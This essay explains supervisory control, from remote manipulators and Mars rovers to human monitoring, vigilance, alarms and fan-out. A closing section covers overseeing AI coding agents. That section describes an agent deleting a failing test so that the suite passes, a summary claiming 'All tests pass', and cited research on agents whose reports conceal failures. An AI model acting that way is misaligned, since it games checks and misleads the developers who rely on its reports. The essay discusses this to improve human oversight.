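To remove a nut that comes free after three half-turns, the operator steers the hand to the nut and presses a button. On the first two pulls the nut resists, so the computer releases it and returns to line 3, which turns the open hand back to its starting angle. On the third pull the nut comes away, the force stays below 100, and the program ends. A second program then carries the nut to a box, using absolute coordinates because the box is always in the same place. The arm then goes back to where the operator had left it, and the computer returns control to the operator. The operator could join the two programs and run both with one button.

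Brooks included line 1 because nuts would be in different places, and the test in line 7 because they would need different numbers of turns. But the program has no check for slipping jaws or a stripped thread. A weak pulling force means that the nut is off only if the nut is still in the jaws. If the jaws slip, the pull also meets no resistance, and the arm carries nothing to the box. If the thread is stripped and the nut spins without moving outwards, every pull meets resistance and the program repeats forever, because no line counts the turns.

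Brooks's program for screwing in a bolt covers more outcomes. High torque during the first turn means that the threads have crossed. If the bolt then pulls out easily, the threads have not caught. If neither happens, the arm keeps turning until the bolt is tight. The program can distinguish these outcomes only because he thought of each one and found a force that would reveal it.

As a general safeguard, SUPERMAN also checked the force on every joint while the computer was in control. If the arm hit something, it backed away, an alarm sounded, and the program stopped until the operator chose to continue or take over. This would detect a collision but not an empty hand, which produces no unusual force. Operators could find some mistakes beforehand by running a program one line at a time at reduced speed.

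### Was it better than steering by hand?

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two, the operator set the arm's speed with either switches or a joystick. The other two used the master–slave arrangement, with or without force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the arm is pushing against.

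The six tasks were fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. Subjects watched on television, with one view or two. Doing each task five times under each condition would have required 1,120 runs, but Brooks and Sheridan reduced the number to 680 because the computer's part of a task always took the same time. For the nut and the valve, they timed how long people took to position the hand and added the computer's fixed time, instead of running the whole task under supervisory control.

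Overall, supervisory control was faster than three of the manual modes. The master–slave arm with force feedback was slightly faster, but its users made more errors, such as collisions. According to the fuller 1979 report, supervisory control helped most with fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button. In sorting and digging, where the operator had to choose each block or spot to dig, both master–slave modes were faster. People adapted their movements as they went, while the computer followed more rigid paths and needed time for its calculations.

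Seven people took part. Brooks was the most experienced, with more than 200 hours of practice on such arms. Four others had about 20 hours of training, and two had three hours. No task had more than three subjects, and Brooks alone did the valve and digging tasks. The untrained subjects gained the most from supervisory control. This makes sense because a program lets a beginner use the skill of the person who wrote it.

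The experiment left out delayed communication, the problem that had led engineers to supervisory control, because Brooks did not have that part ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan argue that a delay could only make manual control worse, so their comparison favoured manual control as much as possible. This is plausible but not certain, because McCandlish's simpler routines had saved almost no time at a 12.8-second delay, and with a delay the operator also finds out later that a program has stopped.

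The timings also exclude the work of writing the programs. If a program takes 20 minutes to write and test and saves 30 seconds per use, it recovers that time only after 40 uses. Supervisory control may be worthwhile sooner if it prevents errors or fatigue. Although they had not planned to measure this, Brooks and Sheridan noticed that subjects got tired and bored and needed rests between manual runs, but did the supervisory runs one after another without complaint.

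While sorting blocks, subjects occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm took the block to the wrong bucket. This error occurred only under supervisory control. A wrong command misdirects the whole movement while every step looks normal, whereas a slip in manual steering moves the arm only a little off course and the operator can correct it at once.

The way operators enter commands therefore affects whether automation helps. Chu, Crooks and Freedy (1980) summed up four years of research for the US Navy in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*. They found that high-level commands helped when a task consisted of separate steps with simple movements, or when the operator could not see well. A display of pending commands could serve as a reminder and help the operator follow progress. But they warned that awkward communication with the computer can make computer-aided control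 worse than manual control.

### The chance of meeting something unforeseen

However good the commands are, a machine that works for long enough will meet a situation that its program doesn't cover. Suppose such situations arise independently of each other, at a constant average rate r, and the operator gives new instructions after a time T. The chance of meeting none of them in that time is exp(−rT), so the chance of meeting at least one is:

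P = 1 − exp(−rT)

If a situation the instructions don't cover arises on average once every 50 hours of operation, r is 0.02 per hour. The chance of meeting one before the next instruction is about 2% if the operator gives instructions hourly, 38% if daily and 97% if weekly.

The risk depends only on the product of r and T, so an operator can lower it either by giving instructions more often or by writing programs that cover more situations. To instruct a machine daily instead of hourly at the same 2% risk, an operator needs a program that leaves an uncovered situation arising once in 50 days instead of once in 50 hours.

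Faster machines make this harder, because a machine that does the same work ten times as fast will meet about ten times as many situations per hour that its instructions don't cover. For software, actions are often easier to count than hours. If each action independently has a chance p of meeting such a situation, the chance of meeting at least one over n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a chance of one in 1,000 per action, the chance is about 18% over 200 actions, which an AI agent may complete within an hour.

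The formula is a rough guide, because problems often come in clusters. A rover on difficult ground today will probably still be on difficult ground tomorrow. Operators also have to estimate r from how often the machine needed help in the past, and that estimate will be too low if the machine sometimes went wrong without anyone noticing, as the arm would have done with an empty hand. The formula gives the chance of a situation the instructions don't cover, not the chance of harm, which depends on whether the machine then stops, requests help or improvises.

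### Wrong goals and wrong modes

Instructions can also fail in situations the operator expected. One reason is that the operator's stated goal differs from the one they have in mind, often because the machine cannot sense the condition they actually want. SUPERMAN's program for opening a valve had no sensor to detect whether the valve was open, so the arm turned the handle until the resistance exceeded a set level, then let go, and the screen displayed "VALVE OPEN". A valve that had rusted shut would resist from the first turn, so the computer would follow the program correctly and display the same message with the valve still closed.

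The operator may also be mistaken about the machine's mode, the setting that determines how it responds to an instruction. One button on SUPERMAN's panel normally ended a program, but it selected absolute coordinates if the operator had just pressed a shift key. The shift applied to only one command, so it was easy to keep track of. Aircraft automation has many modes that last much longer, and some change without a new command from the pilot, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Pilots can lose track of the mode even if they chose the previous one correctly.

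Pilots can be good at routine operation and still have gaps in their knowledge of modes. In the early 1990s researchers tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator, and few had trouble with standard tasks such as changing a route. The researchers also asked the pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would have pushed the throttles forward again. Pilots rarely abandon takeoffs, so normal flying would seldom reveal the gap.

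A mode error contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes the sequence. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

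None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were at idle and it was slowing down. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

The NTSB included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause, along with the crew's poor handling of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late attempt to climb away. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described the complex automation. Either a better understanding of the modes or closer attention to the airspeed might have prevented the crash.

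### A day's or a week's commands at once

Spacecraft operators often have to send instructions at long intervals. *SVOM Ground Support System* (2026) describes how a Chinese–French astronomy satellite receives its general observing programme. Every week the mission centre schedules the next seven days, and controllers send the commands to the satellite in advance. A weekly schedule can't include an unpredicted stellar explosion, so the mission has a separate planning route for "targets of opportunity".

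*The Cyborg Astrobiologist*, an account from 2004, reports that controllers sent the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity practically all of a day's commands before the rovers started up in the morning, rather than steering them with a joystick. The team needed 17 hours to prepare the commands at first, and four or five by July 2004.

The rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, also receives commands at most about once per Martian day. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the command sequences for complex activities can run to thousands of lines. To plan a drive, operators sketch it on a three-dimensional model of the ground, and software turns the sketch into commands. They also draw keep-out zones around hazards that the rover's software cannot detect from the shape of the ground, and they simulate the drive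 before sending it. The trade publication R&D World reports that in a recent test an AI model planned the route, and engineers used a simulation to check the commands against more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

When the ground differs from the plan, the rover's response depends on the driving mode operators chose. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes one mode in which the rover stops before a hazard and another in which it steers around it. Over its first 30 kilometres, Perseverance covered 75% of the distance in the mode that steers around hazards and less than 1% in the mode that only stops. For most of the rest, it followed its commands without checking the ground ahead for hazards. Operators preferred letting the rover steer around unexpected rocks to having it stop at each one and wait until the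 next day.

If the software finds no safe path, the rover stops and its operators plan again. In March 2024 Perseverance entered ground so difficult that this happened on several days. The operators could not shorten the interval between instructions, so for the next two months they planned shorter drives, going only as far as they could safely see. The 35 drives in that period averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives in which the rover found its own way.

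Stopping also caused problems. Rocks that were mostly buried blocked some of the wheels, and the motors stalled. The automatic response sometimes closed a brake while its motor was still moving, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor only five such events over the mission, and one motor had three within 156 Martian days. The team halted all driving until engineers had changed the settings so that the motors came to a controlled stop before the brakes closed.

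Rovers can also change their own schedules. Waldram (2025), in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*, describes software that lets Perseverance adjust its schedule when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected, or when the temperature or battery level differs from the forecast. With a fixed timetable, operators would have to allow extra time for every activity that might run late, and the rover would waste that time whenever it finished early.

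### Prompts and standing instructions

People instruct AI agents mostly in ordinary language. A prompt describes the job at hand, and standing instructions apply to every job. The agent's supplier writes some of these, and users add their own, often in text files that the software loads at the start of each session. A developer's file might explain how to run the tests and forbid changes to a certain folder. Separate settings, called permissions, determine which files and tools the agent can use.

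SUPERMAN's commands had fixed meanings, and the computer rejected an illogical sequence with an error message. A language model generates an agent's next action from the prompt together with program code, error messages and whatever else the agent has read, so a sentence in the prompt has no fixed effect. This lets the agent handle situations nobody listed in advance, but it also means other text may outweigh an instruction, and the developer can't work out what the agent will do by going through the prompt line by line.

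Rover operators spend hours preparing a day's commands, whereas a developer may write a prompt in a minute. The prompt leaves far more for the agent to decide. For example, a developer might ask an agent to replace an old date library and make all the tests pass. One test then fails because it expects a mistake that the old library made. The agent could correct the test, copy the mistake into the new code, or delete the test. Any of these would make the tests pass, but the developer probably wants only the first.

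Agents improvise by default, because a language model will generate some next step for almost any input. To ask a question instead, the model usually has to detect that something is missing. A standing instruction such as "ask before changing a test" makes a question more likely but doesn't guarantee it. To stop an agent dependably, the developer needs a limit outside the model, such as a permission that makes the test files read-only. Like SUPERMAN's force limit, such a permission blocks only actions that someone anticipated.

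Many coding agents also have modes, including one that writes a plan without changing anything and one that edits files without asking. A developer who thinks the agent is in planning mode and types "remove the files we no longer need" may lose files instead of getting a list.

| | SUPERMAN | Perseverance | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the instructions | A short program of exact commands | Up to thousands of exact commands, many generated by software | Prompts and standing instructions in ordinary language, plus permissions |
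| Check before use | Running the program one line at a time | Simulation | Often a written plan, which does not fix each action |
| Typical interval | Seconds to minutes | A Martian day or more | Minutes to hours |
| Response to an uncovered situation | Stops if a force is too high, otherwise carries on | Steers around detected hazards, or stops if it finds no safe path | Improvises, unless the model asks or a permission blocks the action |

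Whether the machine should stop, ask or improvise depends on the state it would stop in and how soon a person could answer. A rover can usually wait safely on level ground. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave both unusable, so its instructions need to include a way to undo the move. Asking works only if someone will answer within the time allowed. Improvising is reasonable when the operator can easily reverse the result.

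## Monitoring: how often to look and what gets missed

No set of instructions covers every situation, so the operator has to check on the machine while it runs. Every check takes time from other work, and between checks the operator knows only what the last one showed. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured how often people look at their instruments and calculated how often they should.

### Faster signals need more looks

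John Senders, an American attention researcher, started from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem in communications engineering. Under this theorem, reconstructing a signal from separate readings requires taking them at a rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency, which is called its bandwidth. Suppose a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds will find it in the same place each time and may conclude that it isn't moving. To follow the swing, they need to look at least every five seconds.

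*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) was motivated by work in aircraft and chemical plants, where people have to look from one instrument to another because the eye sees fine detail in only one place at a time. In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. According to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), the students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, where W is the dial's bandwidth in hertz (cycles per second). This is close to the 2W that the sampling theorem requires.

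Five high-school students later watched six dials, and their looks per second fit a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the fastest dial (0.48 hertz) about 0.47 times per second, about half the 0.96 needed. They looked at the slowest (0.03 hertz) about 0.20 times per second, more than three times the 0.06 needed.

The bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz in both experiments, so both sets of dials needed 2.4 looks per second in total. But the second set included two very slow dials. Senders suspected that the students forgot where the slow pointers had been and went back to check them instead of looking at the fast ones. If so, displaying more detail can do harm, because a reading that hardly ever changes adds little information but still draws looks away from readings that change quickly.

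Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students' looks followed almost the same line as in Senders's experiment, but the students pressed the key within half a second for only about half of the crossings, and for 31% of those on the slowest dial. The test was hard, with about one crossing per second, so it can't predict how much a control room crew would miss.

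The eye tracker also showed that the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and that fast pointers attracted their eyes. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), a follow-up with 33 students, hid every dial except the one the student was looking at. Detection fell from 47% to 31%, and the students almost stopped favouring the fast dials. Apparently they had relied more on noticing movement in their peripheral vision than on remembering which dials were fast. The trials lasted only a minute each, so operators with months of practice may rely more on memory. But operators whose information is on separate screens, or in text that doesn't move, can't use peripheral vision in this way.

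### What a look costs

Bandwidth alone can't determine how often to look, because it doesn't reflect the consequences of missing something or the burden of looking. In 1970 Sheridan proposed a way to calculate how long a supervisor should wait between looks, by weighing the burden of each look against the harm from acting on old information.

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the best strategy in a task of this kind. The supervisor reads a changing input and sets a control to match it as closely as possible. The aim is to minimise the average cost of looking plus the average squared difference between the input and the control. If the supervisor looks at regular intervals, this cost is:

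J(T) = c/T + (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e(t) dt

Here T is the time between looks, c is the penalty for one look, and e(t) is the expected squared error a time t after the last look. The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows how the input tends to change and can express the penalties for a look and for an error in the same units.

In the simplest case, the expected squared error grows at a constant rate b, so e(t) = bt. The average loss per minute is then c/T + bT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/b). If each look adds 8 units of loss (c = 8) and the error grows by 1 unit per minute (b = 1), the best interval is 4 minutes, with a loss of 4 units per minute. Looking every 2 minutes or every 8 minutes raises the loss to 5 units per minute, so the operator doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. If the error grows four times as fast, the best interval falls to 2 minutes, so the operator looks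 twice as often. Under Senders's rule, the operator would look four times as often when a signal speeds up fourfold. The increase is smaller here because each look adds to the loss, and accepting somewhat larger errors keeps the total lower.

Sheridan and Rouse's experiment used filtered random noise as its input. Such a signal keeps returning towards an average, so an old reading eventually becomes no more useful than a guess. Long intervals between readings were sometimes best, but people tended to avoid them. Like the students who kept returning to the slow dials, they spent effort on readings that gained them little.

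### Whether the look comes in time

Sheridan's calculation suits errors that the operator can correct at any time, but many failures have a deadline. Suppose a failure becomes irreversible after 4 minutes, and reading the display and responding takes 1 minute. The operator then has to look within the first 3 minutes. If they look every 10 minutes and the failure is equally likely to begin at any moment, they look in time in 30% of cases. If they notice the fault in 80% of those cases, they stop 24% of failures.

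In general, for a time budget B, a response time R and a probability d that a look reveals the fault, the share of failures stopped is:

P = d × (B − R)/T

This holds as long as the interval T is at least B − R. With shorter intervals, the operator may get more than one chance. The table shows how much operator time this takes if each look lasts 30 seconds and has an 80% chance of revealing the fault.

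| Time between looks | Share of the operator's time | Failures with at least one look in time | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 30% | 24% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 minutes | 17% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 minutes | 33% | 100% | 96% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The last two rows are optimistic, because someone who has misread a display once will often misread it again.

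Whether the extra looks are worthwhile depends on how often failures occur. Suppose there is one every 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. A look can only help with a failure that began in the previous 3 minutes, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming in time to help, and a 1 in 1,250 chance of leading the operator to stop a failure. At half a minute per look, the operator stops one failure for about every ten hours spent looking.

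Monitoring takes ten hours of the operator's time for each failure it stops, whether they look every ten minutes or every three. If stopping a failure is worth more than that, the operator should look at least every three minutes, and if it is worth less, they shouldn't schedule looks for this failure at all. Looking every ten minutes makes sense only if the operator's time becomes more valuable as less of it remains for other work.

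If responding takes longer than the time budget, the operator will be too late however often they look. Responding can also take much longer than expected, because a person who has been doing something else must first work out what is happening.

### Watching for something rare

An operator who checks every three minutes for a failure that occurs once in 50 hours will find nothing wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 checks. People are bad at watching for rare failures, so the 80% in the calculation may be too high.

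The problem came to light in the Second World War, when British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as the watch went on. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and subjects had to report its occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

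Many later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement. Most found that detection stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the decline happened in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline could begin within a few minutes. Detection also got worse when harmless events came faster, even if the proportion of real signals stayed the same.

The decline isn't inevitable. In several experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance then held steady. People who practised with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals became rare. Trainers could give operators such practice by regularly inserting simulated faults.

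Tiredness is only one possible reason for a missed signal. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from harmless events, and criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. Vigilance experiments often find that sensitivity stays the same while the criterion becomes stricter. As people learn how rare signals are, they report fewer doubtful cases, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. This can be a reasonable adjustment. Telling people to concentrate won't change their criterion much, but making false reports less disruptive might, for example by letting an operator ask for a second opinion without stopping the machine.

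### Complacency and trust

Mackworth's subjects had nothing else to do, whereas most supervisors have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, the subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some subjects and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

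After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability, so the faults were detectable. People with other work to do seem to have stopped checking a machine whose behaviour didn't change, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. In later experiments with a similar flight task, people monitored poorly at realistic levels of reliability and got worse as they gained experience with the system.

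But a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. The operator who looks every ten minutes in the earlier example misses 76% of failures while following the schedule perfectly. Before calling operators complacent, researchers need to establish how often those operators should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the strategy with the lowest penalty was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

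The finding that reliability makes no difference to the best strategy can't hold in every case. If an automatic system catches nine out of ten failures in the earlier example, the operator has to spend about 100 hours looking, instead of ten, for each additional failure stopped. It then makes sense to look less often, unless the remaining failures are very harmful. A manager who wants more checks than that has to give the operator time for them.

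Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An operator with this bias may look carefully but give the machine's answer too much weight, whereas a complacent operator fails to look. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down their judgement first, but doing so uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

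Both problems involve trust that doesn't match the machine's actual reliability. Matching the two, which researchers call calibration, is difficult because people learn only from the failures they notice. If an agent makes mistakes in 10 out of 100 jobs and its user notices only three, the user may trust it as if it were 97% reliable, when it is actually 90% reliable. The user could correct this by thoroughly checking a few finished jobs picked at random, including ones that look fine. A single reliability figure can also mislead, since an agent may be reliable on familiar code and poor on a language it has rarely encountered.

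### What alarms solve, and what false alarms cost

With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to check the machine on a schedule. The machine monitors itself continuously and alerts the operator, who can use almost the whole time budget to respond. However, an alarm only covers conditions that someone thought to measure. SUPERMAN's force alarm, for instance, could not signal that the hand was empty.

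Alarms for rare events are also mostly false unless the alarm system is extremely accurate. Suppose a system checks once a minute for the failure that occurs every 50 hours. It detects 95% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks. There are 3,000 checks between failures, so the operator gets about 30 false alarms for each failure, and 97% of all alarms are false.

Dismissing 30 false alarms at half a minute each takes 15 minutes, while looking every three minutes over the same period would take eight hours. The more serious problem is that people stop responding to alarms. The review *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse, where people neglect or switch off automation that could help them. Often the designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition was.

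A less sensitive alarm can therefore protect people better. An operator who comes to ignore half of the alarms in the example will respond to at most 48% of failures. Suppose the designer raises the threshold so that the system detects only 80% of failures but gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. There are now three false alarms per failure. An operator who responds to 90% of alarms will then respond to 72% of failures.

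When alarms are very good, people become complacent again because they start to treat silence as evidence that all is well. The automatic routine in the 1993 flight simulation was a fault detector, and the subjects overlooked the faults it failed to detect. Operators still need to look at the system itself occasionally, mainly to find failures that no alarm covers and to check that the alarm works.

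Eisma and colleagues (2023) recommend that designers of alarms and displays make the most important events the most noticeable and place readings that change quickly close together. Layout had a modest effect in the 2018 experiment, where students caught 53% of crossings when the fast dials were in the middle and 48% when they were in the corners.

### Watching AI agents work

An AI agent gives its user a lot to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues list its written reasoning, plans, tool choices, tool inputs, exchanges with other software and the content it produces. Most of this is text, and it arrives quickly. Watching in real time can help people notice mistakes early, but they often can't keep up.

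If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a developer needs five seconds to read each one, reading them all takes about 17 minutes. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, reading an hour of its work takes about 2.8 hours, so a developer trying to keep up could read only about one action in three. Important actions usually look much like trivial ones in a log. A line that deletes a folder doesn't move or flash, so it doesn't attract the eye as the fast pointers did.

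Developers therefore take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. These findings describe developers' habits but don't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through.

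The shortcuts are reasonable when the plan is accurate and the tests are good, but each source of information can hide particular faults. For instance, the agent in the earlier example, which has to replace an old date library and make all the tests pass, could get a passing result by deleting the test that fails.

| What the developer reads | What it might show |
|---|---|
| The plan | "Replace the library and update the tests", written before the agent met the problem |
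| The agent's summary | "All tests pass", which is true of the tests that remain |
| The action log | One deletion among 200 actions |
| The list of changed files | The deleted test |

Another weakness of the summary is that the agent writes it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and in which their written reasoning did not reflect what had led to their actions. Agents can also misreport what a tool returned. A log is more dependable if the surrounding software records it, because the model can't reword it.

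For code, the list of changed files is usually the best place to start, since it shows the result directly and leaves out the many actions that changed nothing. It won't show emails or payments, which take effect elsewhere. For those the developer needs the log, preferably with software that displays deletions, outgoing messages and payments separately. This software will miss kinds of harm that nobody listed.

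A controlled experiment could compare these sources by planting faults in an agent's work and giving developers only one source: the plan, the summary, the log or the changed files. It would have to measure whether and when developers found each fault, because a developer can restore a deleted test an hour later but not the only copy of a customer database.

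## How many systems one operator can supervise

An operator who can leave a machine alone for several minutes can use that time to look after another one. Much of the economic case for automation depends on this, because a robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves no labour. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without loss of performance. Researchers calculate it from how long a machine works acceptably without attention and how long the operator takes to help it.

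### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Averaged over many runs, the robot's progress falls the longer the user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the user can ignore the robot before its progress falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the user needs to bring that progress back up.

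Suppose the neglect time is nine minutes and the interaction time is one minute. While one robot travels alone for nine minutes, the operator can help nine others for a minute each, which makes ten robots in all. With N for neglect time and I for interaction time, fan-out is:

F = N/I + 1

Ten robots is the upper limit, because reaching it would require the operator to work without rest and each robot to need help exactly when the operator finished with the previous one. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes this ideal switching and ignores false alarms, which take up time without helping any robot.

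A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. At half speed, the robot in the example takes 18 minutes to reach its next obstacle, and fan-out rises from 10 to 19. But the operator still gives one instruction per minute, and each instruction moves one robot the same distance, so 19 slow robots cover no more ground than 10 fast ones. Smarter robots can also have a low fan-out if they are hard to instruct. A robot that works alone for 18 minutes but needs three minutes of instruction has a fan-out of only seven.

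Neglect time also depends partly on the user. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for instance because they saw it heading into a dead end. A user who distrusts the robot will step in even sooner.

Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or by giving the operator more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are working acceptably at a time. Both counts can fall below the formula's prediction for reasons unrelated to the operator's speed. A task with two targets needs at most two robots, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way. The operator also has to remember what each robot is doing, so interaction time grows with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the equation in reverse to calculate interaction time from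 measured fan-out, which is useful because observers can't see when an operator looking at the screen is thinking about a particular robot.

### Machines that wait

A robot that needs help doesn't always get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones). One cause is a queue, when the operator is busy with another machine. Another is that the operator hasn't noticed the problem. With W for the average wait, the formula becomes:

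F = N/(I + W) + 1

If each request in the earlier example waits 0.8 minutes, fan-out falls from 10 to 6.

Treating the wait as fixed is a simplification, because the queue grows with the number of machines. Suppose neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with means of nine minutes and one minute, and the operator notices every request immediately. The average wait is then about 0.7 minutes with six machines and 2 minutes with ten. Putting the ten-machine wait into the formula gives a fan-out of four. The formula is therefore most useful when the wait is measured with about as many machines as the resulting fan-out.

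The formula also counts each minute a machine waits in the queue as a minute of lost operator time, although the operator spends that minute helping another machine. With six machines and a wait of 0.8 minutes, the operator is busy only about 56% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction. Experiments suggest that operators need some slack.

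### Drones, missiles and swarms

Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. They report that in several studies people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each machine can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, that limit would allow one person to supervise seven machines instead of ten.

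A 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation with 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operator redirected individual ones to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures and situation awareness got worse.

Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment to study where the waiting comes from. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They controlled the drones one by one, changing routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected events in one and 13 in the other.

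The participants worked with one of four kinds of computer support, three people to each:

- a table of times and targets;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- a timeline on which the computer also marked busy periods and suggested schedule changes;
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the kind of support. The smallest drop was with automatic firing, so even with that support operators overlooked drones that needed them.

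The suggestions backfired in the busier session. People who received them kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones and then faced long queues. Counting only the time that suggestions save would miss these effects.

These results come from three people per design, all supervising four drones, so the capacities are calculated rather than observed. Cummings and Mitchell also measured lost awareness indirectly, using mouse clicks and time stamps to identify when a drone had a problem and the operator took no action. This could include times when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

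One operator can supervise far more systems by directing them as a group instead of individually. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker reported on field exercises at US Army urban training sites, part of a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA. One commander directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots by assigning tactics, such as surrounding a building, and software worked out what each robot should do. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

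An operator who supervises 100 robots directs them in groups rather than individually. If giving an order takes one minute and the group can then work for nine minutes before it needs another, an operator can keep ten groups going, whether each contains one robot or twenty. Group control suits a search in which losing five robots out of 100 only slows the work a little. It suits robotaxis less well, because each car carries its own passengers and can block a street if it stops.

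### Why an average is not enough

Fan-out uses average times, so it doesn't show whether requests arrive evenly or all at once. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that tracks the operator's workload as it changes. The effect of requests arriving together is easiest to see in a fleet with a shared team of assistants.

A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each needing one minute of remote help every two hours, would make 500 requests an hour, or 8.3 a minute. That would keep 8.3 assistants busy on average. Nine would be enough if requests came evenly, but they don't. With 12 assistants, each would be busy 69% of the time, and if requests arrived at random, the average wait would be about three seconds.

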